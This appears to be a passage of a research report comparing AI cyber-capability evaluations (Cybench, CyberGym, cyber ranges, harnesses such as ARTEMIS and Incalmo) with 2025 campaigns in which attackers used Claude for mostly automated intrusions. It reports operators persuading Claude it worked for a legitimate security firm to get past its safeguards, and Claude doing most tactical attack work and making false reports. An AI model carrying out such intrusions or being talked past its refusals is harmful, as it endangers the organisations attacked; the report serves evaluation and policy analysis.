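In the most direct test, reported in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ten professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a real university network of about 8,000 machines. Participants earned points for the severity and technical difficulty of what they found. The researchers also built a harness called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model gives jobs to other instances and a separate module checks their reports.

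The choice of harness affected the results of OpenAI's GPT-5 much more on the university's network than on Cybench. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the challenges with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with a simpler harness, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. On the university's network, it scored 53.2 points with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with the simpler harness.

Results varied even more for Sonnet 4, which attackers may have used in both 2025 campaigns. It had solved 35% of Cybench with the simpler harness, less than GPT-5. In the live test, a version of ARTEMIS that used Sonnet 4 for the hands-on work came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. With the simpler harness, Sonnet 4 finished near the bottom, and in Claude Code it refused the task. Sonnet 4 was not solely responsible for second place, because the supervising models included others from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.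 But nobody judging it by its Cybench score would have expected it to contribute to such a result.

Success on simulated networks didn't carry over reliably either. Incalmo, a harness Anthropic had used for its own cyber ranges, had done very well on simulated networks but got stuck at the scouting stage and found nothing.

Lin and colleagues had too few participants to draw firm statistical conclusions. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, which made the network easier to attack. The scoring rewarded difficult exploits, whereas a criminal would usually prefer an easy one.

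Sonnet 4 did much worse against an active opponent. In *Cybersecurity AI: Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (2025), researchers ran 23 matches in which teams of AI agents attacked each other's machines while defending their own. Sonnet 4 controlled both the attackers and the defenders. Twelve matches ended in draws, and most teams earned almost no points for attacking. This is a reason for caution about the university result, but attackers in the contest could not leave a defended machine and look for an easier one, as GTG-2002 could.

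CTF scores can also be too high. Milner and colleagues checked whether models had carried out an attack before finding the flag. They could confirm an attack for only 62 to 87% of the flags, depending on the benchmark, with Cybench lowest at 62%. Some of the unconfirmed flags were legitimate. Of 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning, the model had worked out 115 and recalled only 9 from training. The models tested were also newer than those of 2025, so these percentages can't be used to correct Anthropic's scores.

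Public solutions also inflate scores. *CTFusion* (2026) tested AI agents in live competitions, whose solutions were not yet online. Milner and colleagues report a success rate of 6.3% there, compared with 14.4% on a reused public set. The live challenges may also have been harder, but the difference is large enough to make scores on old challenges suspect.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that in Irregular's later tests, Beam averaged 43 to 60% across categories of individual tasks but completed none of the end-to-end scenarios. Irregular concluded that Beam could give skilled attackers limited help with narrow tasks and did not materially change the threat. For an attacker who supplies the plan and the harness, as GTG-1002 did, the scores on individual tasks may be more relevant than the failures on whole scenarios.

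Even an accurate score does not show whether criminals will use the skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) made this point in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, before either campaign came to light. Researchers had shown that language models write effective phishing emails, but the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Writing the emails may never have been what limited phishers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggested asking instead whether a model makes attacks cheaper, easier to run in parallel or accessible to people with less skill. GTG-1002's campaign used public tools against many targets at once, so it would have stood out more on those questions than on a set of puzzles.

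## Comparing the verdict on autonomy with the September 2025 campaign

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025. According to the model's system card, red teamers (testers who play the part of attackers) judged it "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". Two weeks before the release, Anthropic had detected GTG-1002's campaign, in which Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The Claude model used in the campaign was almost certainly older than Sonnet 4.5.

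Anthropic did not identify the red teamers or describe what they had tried, so outsiders can't check their opinion. More is known about the other evidence, a series of simulated attacks on networks of 25 to 50 machines. No model made any progress on five of these networks. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 had "a critical gap" in its ability to run mostly autonomous operations from start to finish, which it thought significantly reduced the risk of catastrophic harm. CyberScoop's *Anthropic touts safety, security improvements in Claude Sonnet 4.5* repeated that conclusion more than a month before Anthropic publicly disclosed GTG-1002.

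### Attacking a simulated network

Anthropic considered these cyber ranges its most realistic test of whether a model could run an attack by itself. They came from Carnegie Mellon University, and *Incalmo* based some of them on real break-ins. One range copies the 2017 theft of data from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. The real attackers got into two web servers through a flaw in Apache Struts, a package for building websites, two months after the flaw became public. On one of the servers they found passwords stored in plain text, which they used to take data from 48 databases. A model attacking the simulated version has to find the web servers, recognise and exploit the flaw, find the passwords and get the data out.

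Each range has a number of critical assets, which are the files or machines an attacker would want most. Anthropic gave each model five attempts per range and used three measures that the Carnegie Mellon researchers had defined. If C is the set of all critical assets in a network, and Gₜ is the set the model takes in attempt t, the measures are:

- **Acquisition:** 1 if the model takes at least one asset in any attempt, so that |Gₜ| ≥ 1 for some t, and 0 otherwise.
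- **Reliability:** the number of attempts, out of five, in which |Gₜ| ≥ 1.
- **Comprehensiveness:** |G₁ ∪ G₂ ∪ … ∪ G₅| / |C|, the share of all the assets that the model takes at least once.

Suppose a network has 48 databases. A model steals databases 1 and 2 on its first attempt, nothing on the next three, and databases 2 and 3 on the fifth. It scores 1 for acquisition and 2 out of 5 for reliability. Its comprehensiveness is 3 out of 48, or about 6%, because database 2 counts only once.

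Acquisition is a lenient measure, since a model meets it by stealing one file in five attempts. Even so, no model acquired anything on five of the nine ranges. On the other four, Sonnet 4.5 did at least as well as earlier models on almost every measure and consistently beat Sonnet 4. It was also the first model to succeed on the "Dumbbell" design, a network of 30 machines, including 15 web servers running a vulnerable version of Struts. Anthropic later reported that Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of its five attempts on the Equifax range.

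Five attempts per range are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Two successes in five are consistent with a true rate from about 5% to 85%, and a model that fails all five could still have a true rate of up to about 45%. The failures are stronger evidence when combined. A model with an 11% chance of success on each attempt would have had about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the 25 attempts at the five failed ranges. Sonnet 4.5 therefore probably had a weakness on these networks, at least with the tools Anthropic gave it.

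### Testing without the harness

Those tools were a plain command line on a Kali Linux machine. In May, Anthropic had tested Opus 4 on three ranges with Incalmo, the harness that gave the Carnegie Mellon paper its name. A model using Incalmo writes short programs instead of typing hacking commands. The programs are made up of five kinds of order: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, look for useful information, and take data out. Ordinary software carries out each order. If the model orders a move to a database server, for example, the software looks up the server's known flaws, picks a matching exploit from a library and runs it. The harness also records every machine and password found so far and can suggest routes through the network, so the model doesn't have to search through its earlier output.

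With Incalmo, Sonnet 4 took at least one critical asset on 37 of 40 networks, and on 28 of them it succeeded in all five attempts. With a command line and a prompt written with an expert's help, it took one on only 3 of the 40 and never got more than 24% of a network's assets. The researchers read the command-line records from some of these attacks and found that 47 to 90% of the models' actions were irrelevant to the attack, depending on the model and the network. The models also got many of the relevant steps wrong. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote a long exploit for the Struts flaw, but it didn't work. Sonnet 4.5 later wrote a working exploit for the same flaw without looking it up.

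The table lists the published range results for the models GTG-1002 could have used, and for Sonnet 4.5.

| Source | Model | Tools | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Opus 4 | Incalmo | Generally better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three ranges; no scores |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Sonnet 4 | None | Not tested |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Opus 4.1 | None | No range result published |
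| *Incalmo* | Sonnet 4 | Incalmo | At least one asset on 37 of 40 networks |
| *Incalmo* | Sonnet 4 | Command line | At least one asset on 3 of 40 networks |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | Command line | Nothing on 5 of 9 ranges; progress on the other 4 |

Anthropic explained in the Sonnet 4.5 card that it had dropped the harness because the models had become more capable. This is a sensible way to measure how much models have improved without specialised help. But an attacker can add a harness back, and GTG-1002 had built its own. The September result is therefore good evidence about Sonnet 4.5 by itself but much weaker evidence about what a well-equipped group could do with it. Anthropic also acknowledged in the card that better harnesses, looser computing limits and repeated attempts might reveal hacking ability that existing tests had missed.

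An older model with better tools could probably have made progress on the five ranges where every model failed with a command line. Sonnet 4 with the Incalmo harness failed on only three of the paper's 40 networks. If Anthropic took its ranges from that set, Sonnet 4 with Incalmo must have had at least partial success on two or more of those five.

Incalmo's success doesn't carry over directly to GTG-1002's harness, however, because the two worked differently. Incalmo leaves the hands-on work to ordinary software, and Anthropic noted in its summary of an early version that the developers had built some of that software with the test networks in mind. GTG-1002 gave the hands-on work to other instances of Claude, which ran public hacking tools.

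The Carnegie Mellon researchers tried a design closer to GTG-1002's on three networks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet planned the attack and carried out every order itself, but took nothing on any of them. Results with Sonnet 4 were similar. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled only the moves between machines and ordinary software did the rest, the attack succeeded on all three networks.

That experiment gave the model less support than GTG-1002 did. To save money, the researchers limited the model to ten interactions per order, and nobody checked its work along the way. The results still suggest that splitting an attack into small jobs for Claude is not enough for the attack to succeed. GTG-1002's operators, its choice of tools or its larger budget probably explain the difference in results.

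*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of AI systems for security testing, concludes that ranges can test whether a model coordinates an attack across many machines, but that they are too small, simple and static to support conclusions about large corporate networks. This is a reason for caution about both successes and failures on a range. The model faces no active defenders, but it also cannot switch to an easier target, as GTG-1002 could.

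### Three meanings of autonomy

An operation can be autonomous because the model performs most of the actions, because it works most of the time without anyone present, or because it makes the decisions. GTG-1002's operation was autonomous in some of these senses but not others.

Anthropic's best-known figure, 80 to 90% of tactical work, is closest to a share of actions, because Anthropic based it on the operation's pace, number of requests and patterns of activity. A share of actions counts a routine scan the same as a decision to attack a government agency. By this measure, an ordinary network scanner would be almost completely autonomous, because it sends thousands of requests after a single human command.

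The share of working time can be calculated from the two examples in the incident report. If people work for h minutes and Claude for a minutes, the human share is:

h / (h + a)

In the example where Claude found and exploited a flaw, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The human share of the working time was therefore between 2 / (2 + 240), or about 1%, and 10 / (10 + 60), or about 14%. If short reviews went with short runs and long reviews with long ones, the share was only 3 to 4%. In the database example, Claude worked for two to six hours and a human reviewed for five to twenty minutes, which also gives a range of about 1 to 14%.

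Anthropic's estimate for the whole operation is higher, at 10 to 20% of total effort. This may be because it includes other work, such as choosing targets and persuading Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm, or because the two examples needed less supervision than usual. Anthropic did not explain how it measured effort.

None of these figures clearly includes the time people spent building the harness. Suppose, for illustration, that building it took 400 hours and that Claude worked for 10 hours on each of 30 targets. People would have supplied 400 of the 700 hours, or 57%, not counting time spent on review. In a second campaign with the same harness, the human share would fall to almost nothing. The time saved therefore depends on whether one measures the first campaign to use the harness or later ones.

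The operators could also have been busy even if each job took little of their time. Someone who spends 10 minutes on every four hours of Claude's work can supervise about two dozen jobs at once. For an attacker, the main practical benefit of a low human share is that the same staff can go after many more targets.

The campaign was much less autonomous when judged by who made the decisions. People picked the targets and approved each escalation, and Anthropic estimated that they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks* quotes Jeff Sims, who called the campaign an advance towards autonomous attacks but said it was "still gated by human reasoning" at important points. He expected machines to take over those decisions soon.

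| Meaning of autonomy | Sonnet 4.5 on the ranges | GTG-1002's campaign | Was the campaign mostly autonomous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions | All by the model | 80 to 90% by Claude | Yes |
| Share of working time | All by the model | About 86 to 99% by Claude in the two examples, leaving out the harness | Yes |
| Freedom from human decisions | No human decisions after the opening instructions | People approved each escalation | No |

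The operators' approvals don't prove that Claude needed them. Spies have good reason to keep control even when their tools could continue alone, because one careless move can expose the operation. But the operators also had to check Claude's work for false reports, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Without a run in which nobody intervened, there is no way to tell how many of the approvals Claude needed.

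*Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation*, an outside test by Irregular, reports that the model sometimes found several ways to solve a challenge, some of them correct, and then tried none because it had low confidence in them or was distracted by the number of options. An operator could fix that in a minute by telling the model which one to try. The two to ten minutes of human time in Anthropic's example could therefore have contributed far more to the attack than their share of the total time suggests.

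Irregular also found that the model struggled to chain many complex steps together and concluded that it would give a moderately skilled attacker "only limited help". That conclusion is harder to reconcile with the campaign than the red teamers' opinion is, because it concerns a person working with the model rather than the model alone. Irregular based it on the model's failure at most hard challenges, but a model that fails them may still give a lot of help to an attacker who relies on known flaws and public tools. GTG-1002's staff were probably more than moderately skilled, so the campaign doesn't disprove Irregular's conclusion, but it weakens the reasoning behind it.

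### Whether the verdict and the campaign conflict

The Sonnet 4.5 card does not define "mostly autonomous", so Anthropic's tests are the best guide to its meaning. No human approved a plan, corrected an error or chose between options during the cyber range tests, and the card refers to operations carried out from start to finish. On that reading, the verdict concerned attacks in which humans made almost no decisions, which does not describe GTG-1002's campaign.

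The word "mostly" is a problem for this defence, because an operation with four to six human decisions and hours of unsupervised work between them is mostly autonomous in the ordinary sense. Anthropic used similar language in November, when it described GTG-1002's campaign as largely carried out without human intervention at scale. A reader who compared the two documents could reasonably conclude that one was wrong.

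Anthropic's reason for testing autonomy also favours the broader meaning. Anthropic worried in the September card that models could let less skilled groups carry out more high-consequence attacks, which it thought would generally require "substantial automation of most parts" of an attack. Claude automated most parts of GTG-1002's attacks, so the campaign reached the degree of automation Anthropic was watching for. However, the campaign is not an example of the danger Anthropic described, because GTG-1002 was not an unskilled group.

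The red teamers' separate claim that the model couldn't conduct advanced operations holds up better. GTG-1002 used public tools, and Anthropic told Congress that the campaign had produced no new attack techniques. Anthropic called the operation "highly sophisticated", but that could refer to the harness, the organisation and the number of simultaneous intrusions, and people supplied much of this.

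The forum user baybar thought the campaign clearly showed that Sonnet 4.5 could conduct advanced, mostly autonomous operations, because an earlier model, presumably Opus 4.1 or possibly Sonnet 4, had already done so and Sonnet 4.5 had better scores than its predecessors. The inference from the older model to the newer one is sound as far as ability goes, since Sonnet 4.5 also did better than Sonnet 4 on the ranges. The inference from the campaign to what a model can do alone is weaker, because GTG-1002's results came from Claude, a purpose-built harness and human operators together, while the verdict was about Sonnet 4.5 with nobody helping.

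Baybar also drew the wider lesson that people will keep discovering what a model can do for months or even years after its release. The range results support a limited version of this. Sonnet 4's score went from 3 networks to 37 without any change to the model, so a test at release can miss most of what the model can do with a later harness. The range results don't show that Anthropic misread its own scores.

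### What Anthropic knew when it published the card

Anthropic as a company very likely knew about the campaign by 29 September, since it had finished mapping it a few days earlier. A commenter in baybar's thread guessed that the people who wrote the card may have known about the attack and decided that it didn't count as mostly autonomous. The commenter also found the wording ambiguous and agreed that the card understated the model's abilities.

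This guess fits the dates, but there are other explanations. The investigators and the testers were on different teams, and the hacking pages of the 150-page card could have been finished before the investigation ended. Anthropic may also have kept quiet on purpose. It had only just notified victims and worked with the authorities, and mentioning the case publicly so soon could have shown the attackers how much it had found.

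Secrecy would explain why the card doesn't mention GTG-1002, but not why its conclusion is so broad. Anthropic wrote that "current AI models", not just Sonnet 4.5, lacked the capabilities needed to substantially increase cyber-enabled catastrophes, so the statement also covered whichever model GTG-1002 had used. It may still have been true, because an espionage campaign with about four successful break-ins is far from a catastrophe. But Anthropic could have defined the phrase "mostly-autonomous", or left it out, without revealing anything about the investigation. When it revised the card on 10 October, the only change it logged was a correction to an author's name in a footnote.

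The card also predicted that hacking ability would keep improving "in future generations, potentially quite quickly". Attackers had already used an earlier generation for the kind of operation that this warning seemed to place in the future.

### What Anthropic wrote afterwards

Anthropic does not appear to have explained the difference between the September verdict and the campaign. It comes closest in one sentence of its November report, where it wrote that it had predicted these capabilities would continue to develop but was struck by how quickly they had done so at scale. Anthropic admits surprise there at the pace and size of the change, but not an error in the tests. The sentence also doesn't address autonomy, which was the subject of both the September verdict and the November report's headline figures.

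In the card for Opus 4.5, released later in November, Anthropic described the campaign as "in part automated by AI". This is much weaker than its earlier language about an attack largely executed without human intervention, though both descriptions are compatible with the facts. The weaker phrase gives some support to the commenter's guess that Anthropic didn't regard the campaign as mostly autonomous.

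In the same passage Anthropic wrote that the threat could change as models became more autonomous, and that it might then have to reconsider which assessments it performs. The tests in the Opus 4.5 card don't show such a change yet. Anthropic repeated its May statement that network challenges and ranges with a harness were its key indicators of catastrophic risk, but the list of tests no longer includes the ranges, and the card gives no results for them. The card also reports that a Claude model solved a network challenge unassisted for the first time, though Anthropic had already credited the Claude 4 models with this in May. Anthropic probably reused old text. That is a small fault, but the card gave readers less evidence about autonomy than the Sonnet 4.5 card did.

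Irregular had rated Sonnet 4.5 as only a limited help to attackers. A month after Anthropic's report on the campaign, Irregular wrote in *A Frontier Fortnight* that the case had made the risks of new models "clearer than ever".

By January 2026, Anthropic was using the range results to warn that Claude models could now attack networks of dozens of machines with standard tools, and that barriers to fairly autonomous hacking were falling rapidly. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quoted this warning from a company post, which also described Sonnet 4.5 taking all the simulated personal data in the Equifax range. Anthropic's step-by-step account of one attack on that range lists only "2+ database files", so the complete theft may have come from another attempt.

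The January figures match the September ones, with success on a minority of ranges and no meaningful progress on five of nine without the harness. In September, Anthropic treated the five failures as reassuring, but in January it put the successes first and listed the failures as caveats. Both readings are accurate, but the January one would have given defenders a better idea of what GTG-1002 was already doing when the September card came out.

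## Checking the first results against later tests of the same models

A released model stays the same while the software around it improves, so a retest can show whether the first test underestimated it. If a better harness, more attempts or a larger budget raises the score sharply, weak elicitation would help explain why attackers got more out of Claude than expected from the verdicts. If the score barely changes, the explanation must be something the testers left out.

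The retests of Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 are patchy. Anthropic retested older models in September 2025 mainly to show how much better Sonnet 4.5 was, and AISI has used its largest budgets on newer models.

### Sonnet 4 on CyberGym

The cleanest retest of a candidate model uses CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 real flaws from 188 open-source projects. The model gets a project's unrepaired code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that crashes the program. The input counts only if it crashes the old version and not the repaired one, which shows that it triggered the described flaw. A human expert needs about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report.

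In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran the Claude models in OpenHands, a general-purpose programming harness, with at most 100 rounds of commands per flaw. Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9% of the flaws and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9%.

Anthropic repeated the test for the Sonnet 4.5 system card. It kept the benchmark's limit of $2 per attempt but used its own harness and looser limits on tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. The original setup capped each response at 2,048 tokens. Anthropic gave the model a working memory of 200,000 tokens and let it start afresh up to ten times with a summary of its earlier work. Sonnet 4 did better than it had for Wang and colleagues, which Anthropic thought was probably due to the harness and the looser limits.

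The new setup can't have raised Sonnet 4's score by much, though. In Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), a post that accompanied the card, Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of the flaws under the same $2 limit, and Sonnet 4 scored significantly lower. The new setup therefore added less than 11 percentage points to Sonnet 4's original 17.9%. The first test underestimated Sonnet 4, but the model still failed to reproduce most of the flaws in the later one.

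Repeated attempts made a bigger difference. When Anthropic dropped the cost limit and allowed 30 attempts, Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 66.7% of the flaws, at about $45 per flaw attempted. If every flaw had been equally hard, with a 28.9% chance of success each time, 30 attempts would have reproduced almost all of them. The model still failed on a third, so retrying helps with some flaws but hardly at all with others.

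When a model's input also crashes the repaired version of its target, the model has hit a different flaw, one that nobody had described to it. On the public leaderboard, Sonnet 4 did this for about 2% of targets. Sonnet 4.5 did it for 5% in one attempt and for more than 33% in 30. The gap between 2% and 33% doesn't show that the newer model was much better at finding new flaws. Anthropic reported in the card that with 30 attempts each, newer models were less likely than older ones to hit a different flaw, because they were better at finding the one they had been asked for. If that trend holds for Sonnet 4, its rate would also have risen from about 2% to more than a third with 30 attempts.

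Most of these crashes are of little use to an attacker. Wang and colleagues collected 759 inputs that crashed repaired programs. Of these, 35 still crashed the latest versions, and they were caused by about ten previously unknown flaws. Anthropic had Sonnet 4.5 sort through 197 crashes from its own tests, and six looked promising. CyberGym is also limited to memory errors in C and C++ programs, and neither of the main campaigns is known to have exploited such errors.

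### What the "sizable overhang" could include

Anthropic concluded from these tests that existing tests might have missed a good deal of the models' ability, which the card called a "sizable overhang". In the accompanying post, it added that running a test many times better represents a motivated attacker, and had revealed impressive performance even from models several generations old.

This is close to an admission that some earlier scores were too low, but it applies only partly to the May 2025 verdict. Anthropic had already let Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 try each challenge 30 times, so their May scores included most of what an attacker could gain by retrying. If the May tests underestimated the models, the more likely causes are the basic harness and the limits on how long the models could work.

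### Which Cybench scores can be compared

Anthropic has used Cybench for every candidate model, so it should be the easiest place to look for an underestimate. But the company changed the number of challenges in each test and didn't always report the same number of attempts.

| Model | Date of test | Challenges | Attempts at each | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 34 | 30 | 44% |
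| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | September 2025 | 37 | 10 | 35.9% |
| Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 39 | 30 | 56% |
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | 39 | 30 | 56% |
| Opus 4 | August 2025 | 35 | 30 | 46% |
| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 35 | 30 | 51% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 37 | 10 | 76.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 37 | 30 | Over 80% |

The two scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show what goes wrong when the conditions differ. The model appears to have lost eight percentage points in seven months, although nobody had changed it. Suppose that in February it could reliably solve 12 of the 34 challenges and was lucky with three others, which it solves on only 5% of attempts. That gives 15 solves, or 44%. With ten attempts instead of 30, its chance of solving each of the three lucky ones is:

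1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

On average it would then solve 12 + 3 × 0.4 = 13.2 challenges. If it solved none of the three challenges Anthropic added, its score would be 13.2 out of 37, or about 36%. The example is invented, but it shows that fewer attempts and three extra challenges are enough to produce the whole drop.

By contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 35.9% and Sonnet 4.5's 76.5% can be compared fairly, because both models had ten attempts at the same 37 challenges in the same round of testing. The difference is about 15 challenges, far too many to be due to chance. It measures progress between the two models, but doesn't show whether the February test underestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

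A rough check is possible for Opus 4.1. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4.5 had passed 80% with 30 attempts, a lead of roughly 20 percentage points. The card doesn't name the model it led, but if that was Opus 4.1, then Opus 4.1 solved about 60% of the 37 challenges, or 22. In August it had solved 18 of 35. To reach 22, it would have had to solve about two challenges that it had failed the month before, even if it solved both of the added ones. Two identical models often differ by that much by chance, so the retest isn't evidence that Opus 4.1 had much hidden ability on this kind of problem.

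TakeOverBench, a website that tracks model results, lists Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 at 38% on Cybench and Sonnet 4 at 35%. If those scores come from single attempts, they are compatible with Anthropic's higher figures. Anyone who mistook them for a retest would wrongly conclude that the models had got worse.

Anthropic's other hacking challenges are also hard to compare. For the May scores, Anthropic allowed 30 attempts, but for the 23 private challenges in the Sonnet 4.5 card, it reported the average success rate on a single attempt. That difference alone could make an older model score much lower in September than in May.

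### Larger token budgets

Testers usually stop a model after a fixed number of tokens or rounds, mainly to save money. An attacker with more to spend can let it continue. In early 2026, AISI and Irregular each ran a set of private hacking tasks with limits far above the usual ones, at 50 million tokens per attempt for AISI and 1,000 rounds for Irregular.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that all the models did better with a larger token budget, but those released in November 2025 gained more than their predecessors. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget had passed 10 million tokens. AISI wrote that until recently extra budget had rarely changed results, because models lost track of what they had done and couldn't recover from failures. The models that attackers may have used in the two 2025 campaigns came out before this change. A larger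 budget would probably have raised their scores somewhat, but less than it raises the scores of current models.

The cost would not have stopped an attacker from trying. At the 50-million limit, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and at most $60. GTG-1002 could easily have paid that for each task, and so could a criminal who was demanding at least $75,000 per victim.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested more precisely whether models had reached their limit. They compared a model's score at the largest budget, B, with its score at half that budget:

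g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the score in percentage points, and g is the estimated number of points that a tenfold increase in tokens would add. The researchers counted a model as levelled off if g was below 1.

On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, none of the ten models' scores had levelled off at 50 million tokens. The oldest model, OpenAI's o3, came out in April 2025, a month before Opus 4. This suggests that single-challenge scores from that period were lower bounds on what the models could do, although a very small gain was enough for a model to count as "still improving".

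Of the three main candidates, the study included only Opus 4, which the researchers also tested on tasks other than hacking. The most relevant test was TerminalBench, in which a model carries out tasks by typing commands. Opus 4 was still improving when it reached the limit of 10 million tokens. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it levelled off earlier than most later models. These results fit what AISI found in hacking, but they are indirect evidence of how Opus 4 would have done on a network attack.

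AISI has published one hacking result for Opus 4 itself. In its account of testing Mythos Preview, it plotted Opus 4's success on non-expert and apprentice challenges, averaged over ten runs of up to 2.5 million tokens. For the harder practitioner and expert challenges, it plotted only models released since August 2025 and allowed 50 million tokens. The published result therefore can't show how Opus 4 would have done on harder challenges or with more tokens.

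AISI's *More compute, more capability* indicates how much a small token budget can understate a model's capability. It estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 40 minutes to about four hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts Sonnet 4.5 at only 16 minutes with the smaller budget. Even if a larger budget had produced the same roughly sixfold increase, Sonnet 4.5 would have reached less than two hours.

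A better harness can partly replace a larger token budget. In its 2025 trends report, UK AISI found that its best harness needed only about 13% of the tokens an unimproved one did to reach a 25% success rate on hacking tasks. A group with a purpose-built harness, such as GTG-1002, might therefore have done as well as a group with an unimproved harness and a much larger token budget.

### Several generations on one attack

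AISI's range "The Last Ones" is the best public test of how successive models handle a long attack, because the institute has run it on models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview. The model starts with access to the network, and the attack has 32 steps, including stealing credentials, moving between machines and taking data from a protected database. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16.

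AISI's account of these runs does not list Opus 4, Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. It does list Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a less likely candidate for the model GTG-2002 used, but AISI published that model's result only as a line on a chart. AISI also stopped its runs at 10 million tokens, while newer models could use up to 100 million. No model has finished the range with fewer than 30 million tokens, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no realistic chance of finishing. Its progress can be compared fairly with that of other models only up to 10 million tokens.

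Sonnet 4.5 had five runs at the full budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that its progress had levelled off, which by their measure means that doubling its budget from 50 million to 100 million tokens gained it less than a tenth of a step on average. They thought it had probably reached the limits of its ability. Sonnet 4.5 was newer than all three main candidates and beat them on most hacking tests. If extra tokens couldn't get it further through the network, they probably wouldn't have got Opus 4 or Opus 4.1 much further either.

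That inference is weaker because AISI has found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. It also holds only for AISI's simple harness. The Incalmo harness improved Sonnet 4's performance on simulated networks far more than extra tokens or attempts have improved any candidate model's performance in a retest.

The retests therefore support the argument that the first tests underestimated the models, but much more strongly for attacks across a network than for single challenges like those in Cybench. The first results for network attacks depended heavily on the harness, while the known retests changed the 2025 models' results on single challenges only modestly.

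### How soon Cybench stopped separating models

In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed more than half of the Cybench challenges that Anthropic gave it, even with 30 attempts at each. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was solving every one on the first attempt. AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had already reached about 100% with 30 attempts. Once two models solve every challenge, the benchmark can't show which is better at hacking or how far either model's ability exceeds what it tests.

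AISI has had the same problem with its own narrow tasks. Without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, the newest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate how long a task they can handle. It keeps the cap so it can still compare models, and accepts that the results understate what the models can do.

Cybench could still be a useful test of the 2025 models, because they had plenty of room to improve on it. Nobody appears to have published a run of Opus 4 or Opus 4.1 on it with a 2026 harness and tens of millions of tokens per attempt. At AISI's average of $10 a run, ten attempts at each of 37 challenges would cost about $3,700.

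## Judging uplift and scale against the cards' own risk thresholds

Whether the campaigns fell short of a catastrophe depends on what Anthropic meant by "catastrophe." The company described that harm in the RSP and in two system cards, using different terms each time.

### How Anthropic described the danger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines the ability the company was watching for as one that could "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples are finding new chains of zero-days, developing complex malware, and running extensive network intrusions that are hard to detect.

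Anthropic did not turn this definition into a threshold because it did not yet know where the line should fall or which safeguards should follow. It also thought stricter safeguards might prove unnecessary if the same skills helped defenders enough, and it planned to decide in a later version. The change log in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* shows that in March 2025 the company added a threshold for weapons development and split its threshold for AI research in two, but still had none for hacking.

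In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic informally used "ASL-3" for hacking abilities that could substantially uplift unsophisticated attackers or "scale out elite actors", and "ASL-4" for abilities that could substantially uplift sophisticated state attackers or massively scale up their operations. In Anthropic's policy, these labels refer to safeguards, so a model could match the informal "ASL-3" description without any rule requiring ASL-3 safeguards.

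The card also describes how an ASL-3 model might do damage. Such a model could make attacks of a kind already known to cause economic catastrophe somewhat more common, either by helping low-level groups attack poorly protected targets or by letting elite groups, perhaps with a harness built with expert knowledge, run many operations at once. Alternatively, unsophisticated criminals could carry out many more small attacks. For ASL-4, the main worry was that a poorly resourced state could start to operate like the best hacking groups in the world. Anthropic thought this would most likely require a model with expert or superhuman skill at finding and exploiting new flaws.

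The card puts the cost of an average attack on a large company at a few million to tens of millions of dollars, and the direct cost of all attacks at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Anthropic did not say how much a model would have to add to this existing damage for the increase to count as catastrophic.

Four months later, in the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic listed three threats:

- Less sophisticated groups could carry out more high-consequence attacks.
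- The number of lower-consequence attacks, such as ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, could rise dramatically. This would generally take a good deal of automated scouting and attacking.
- The most advanced attacks, especially those by states, could become more common or more damaging. The model would have to be very sophisticated, but it might need to supply only a small part of each attack.

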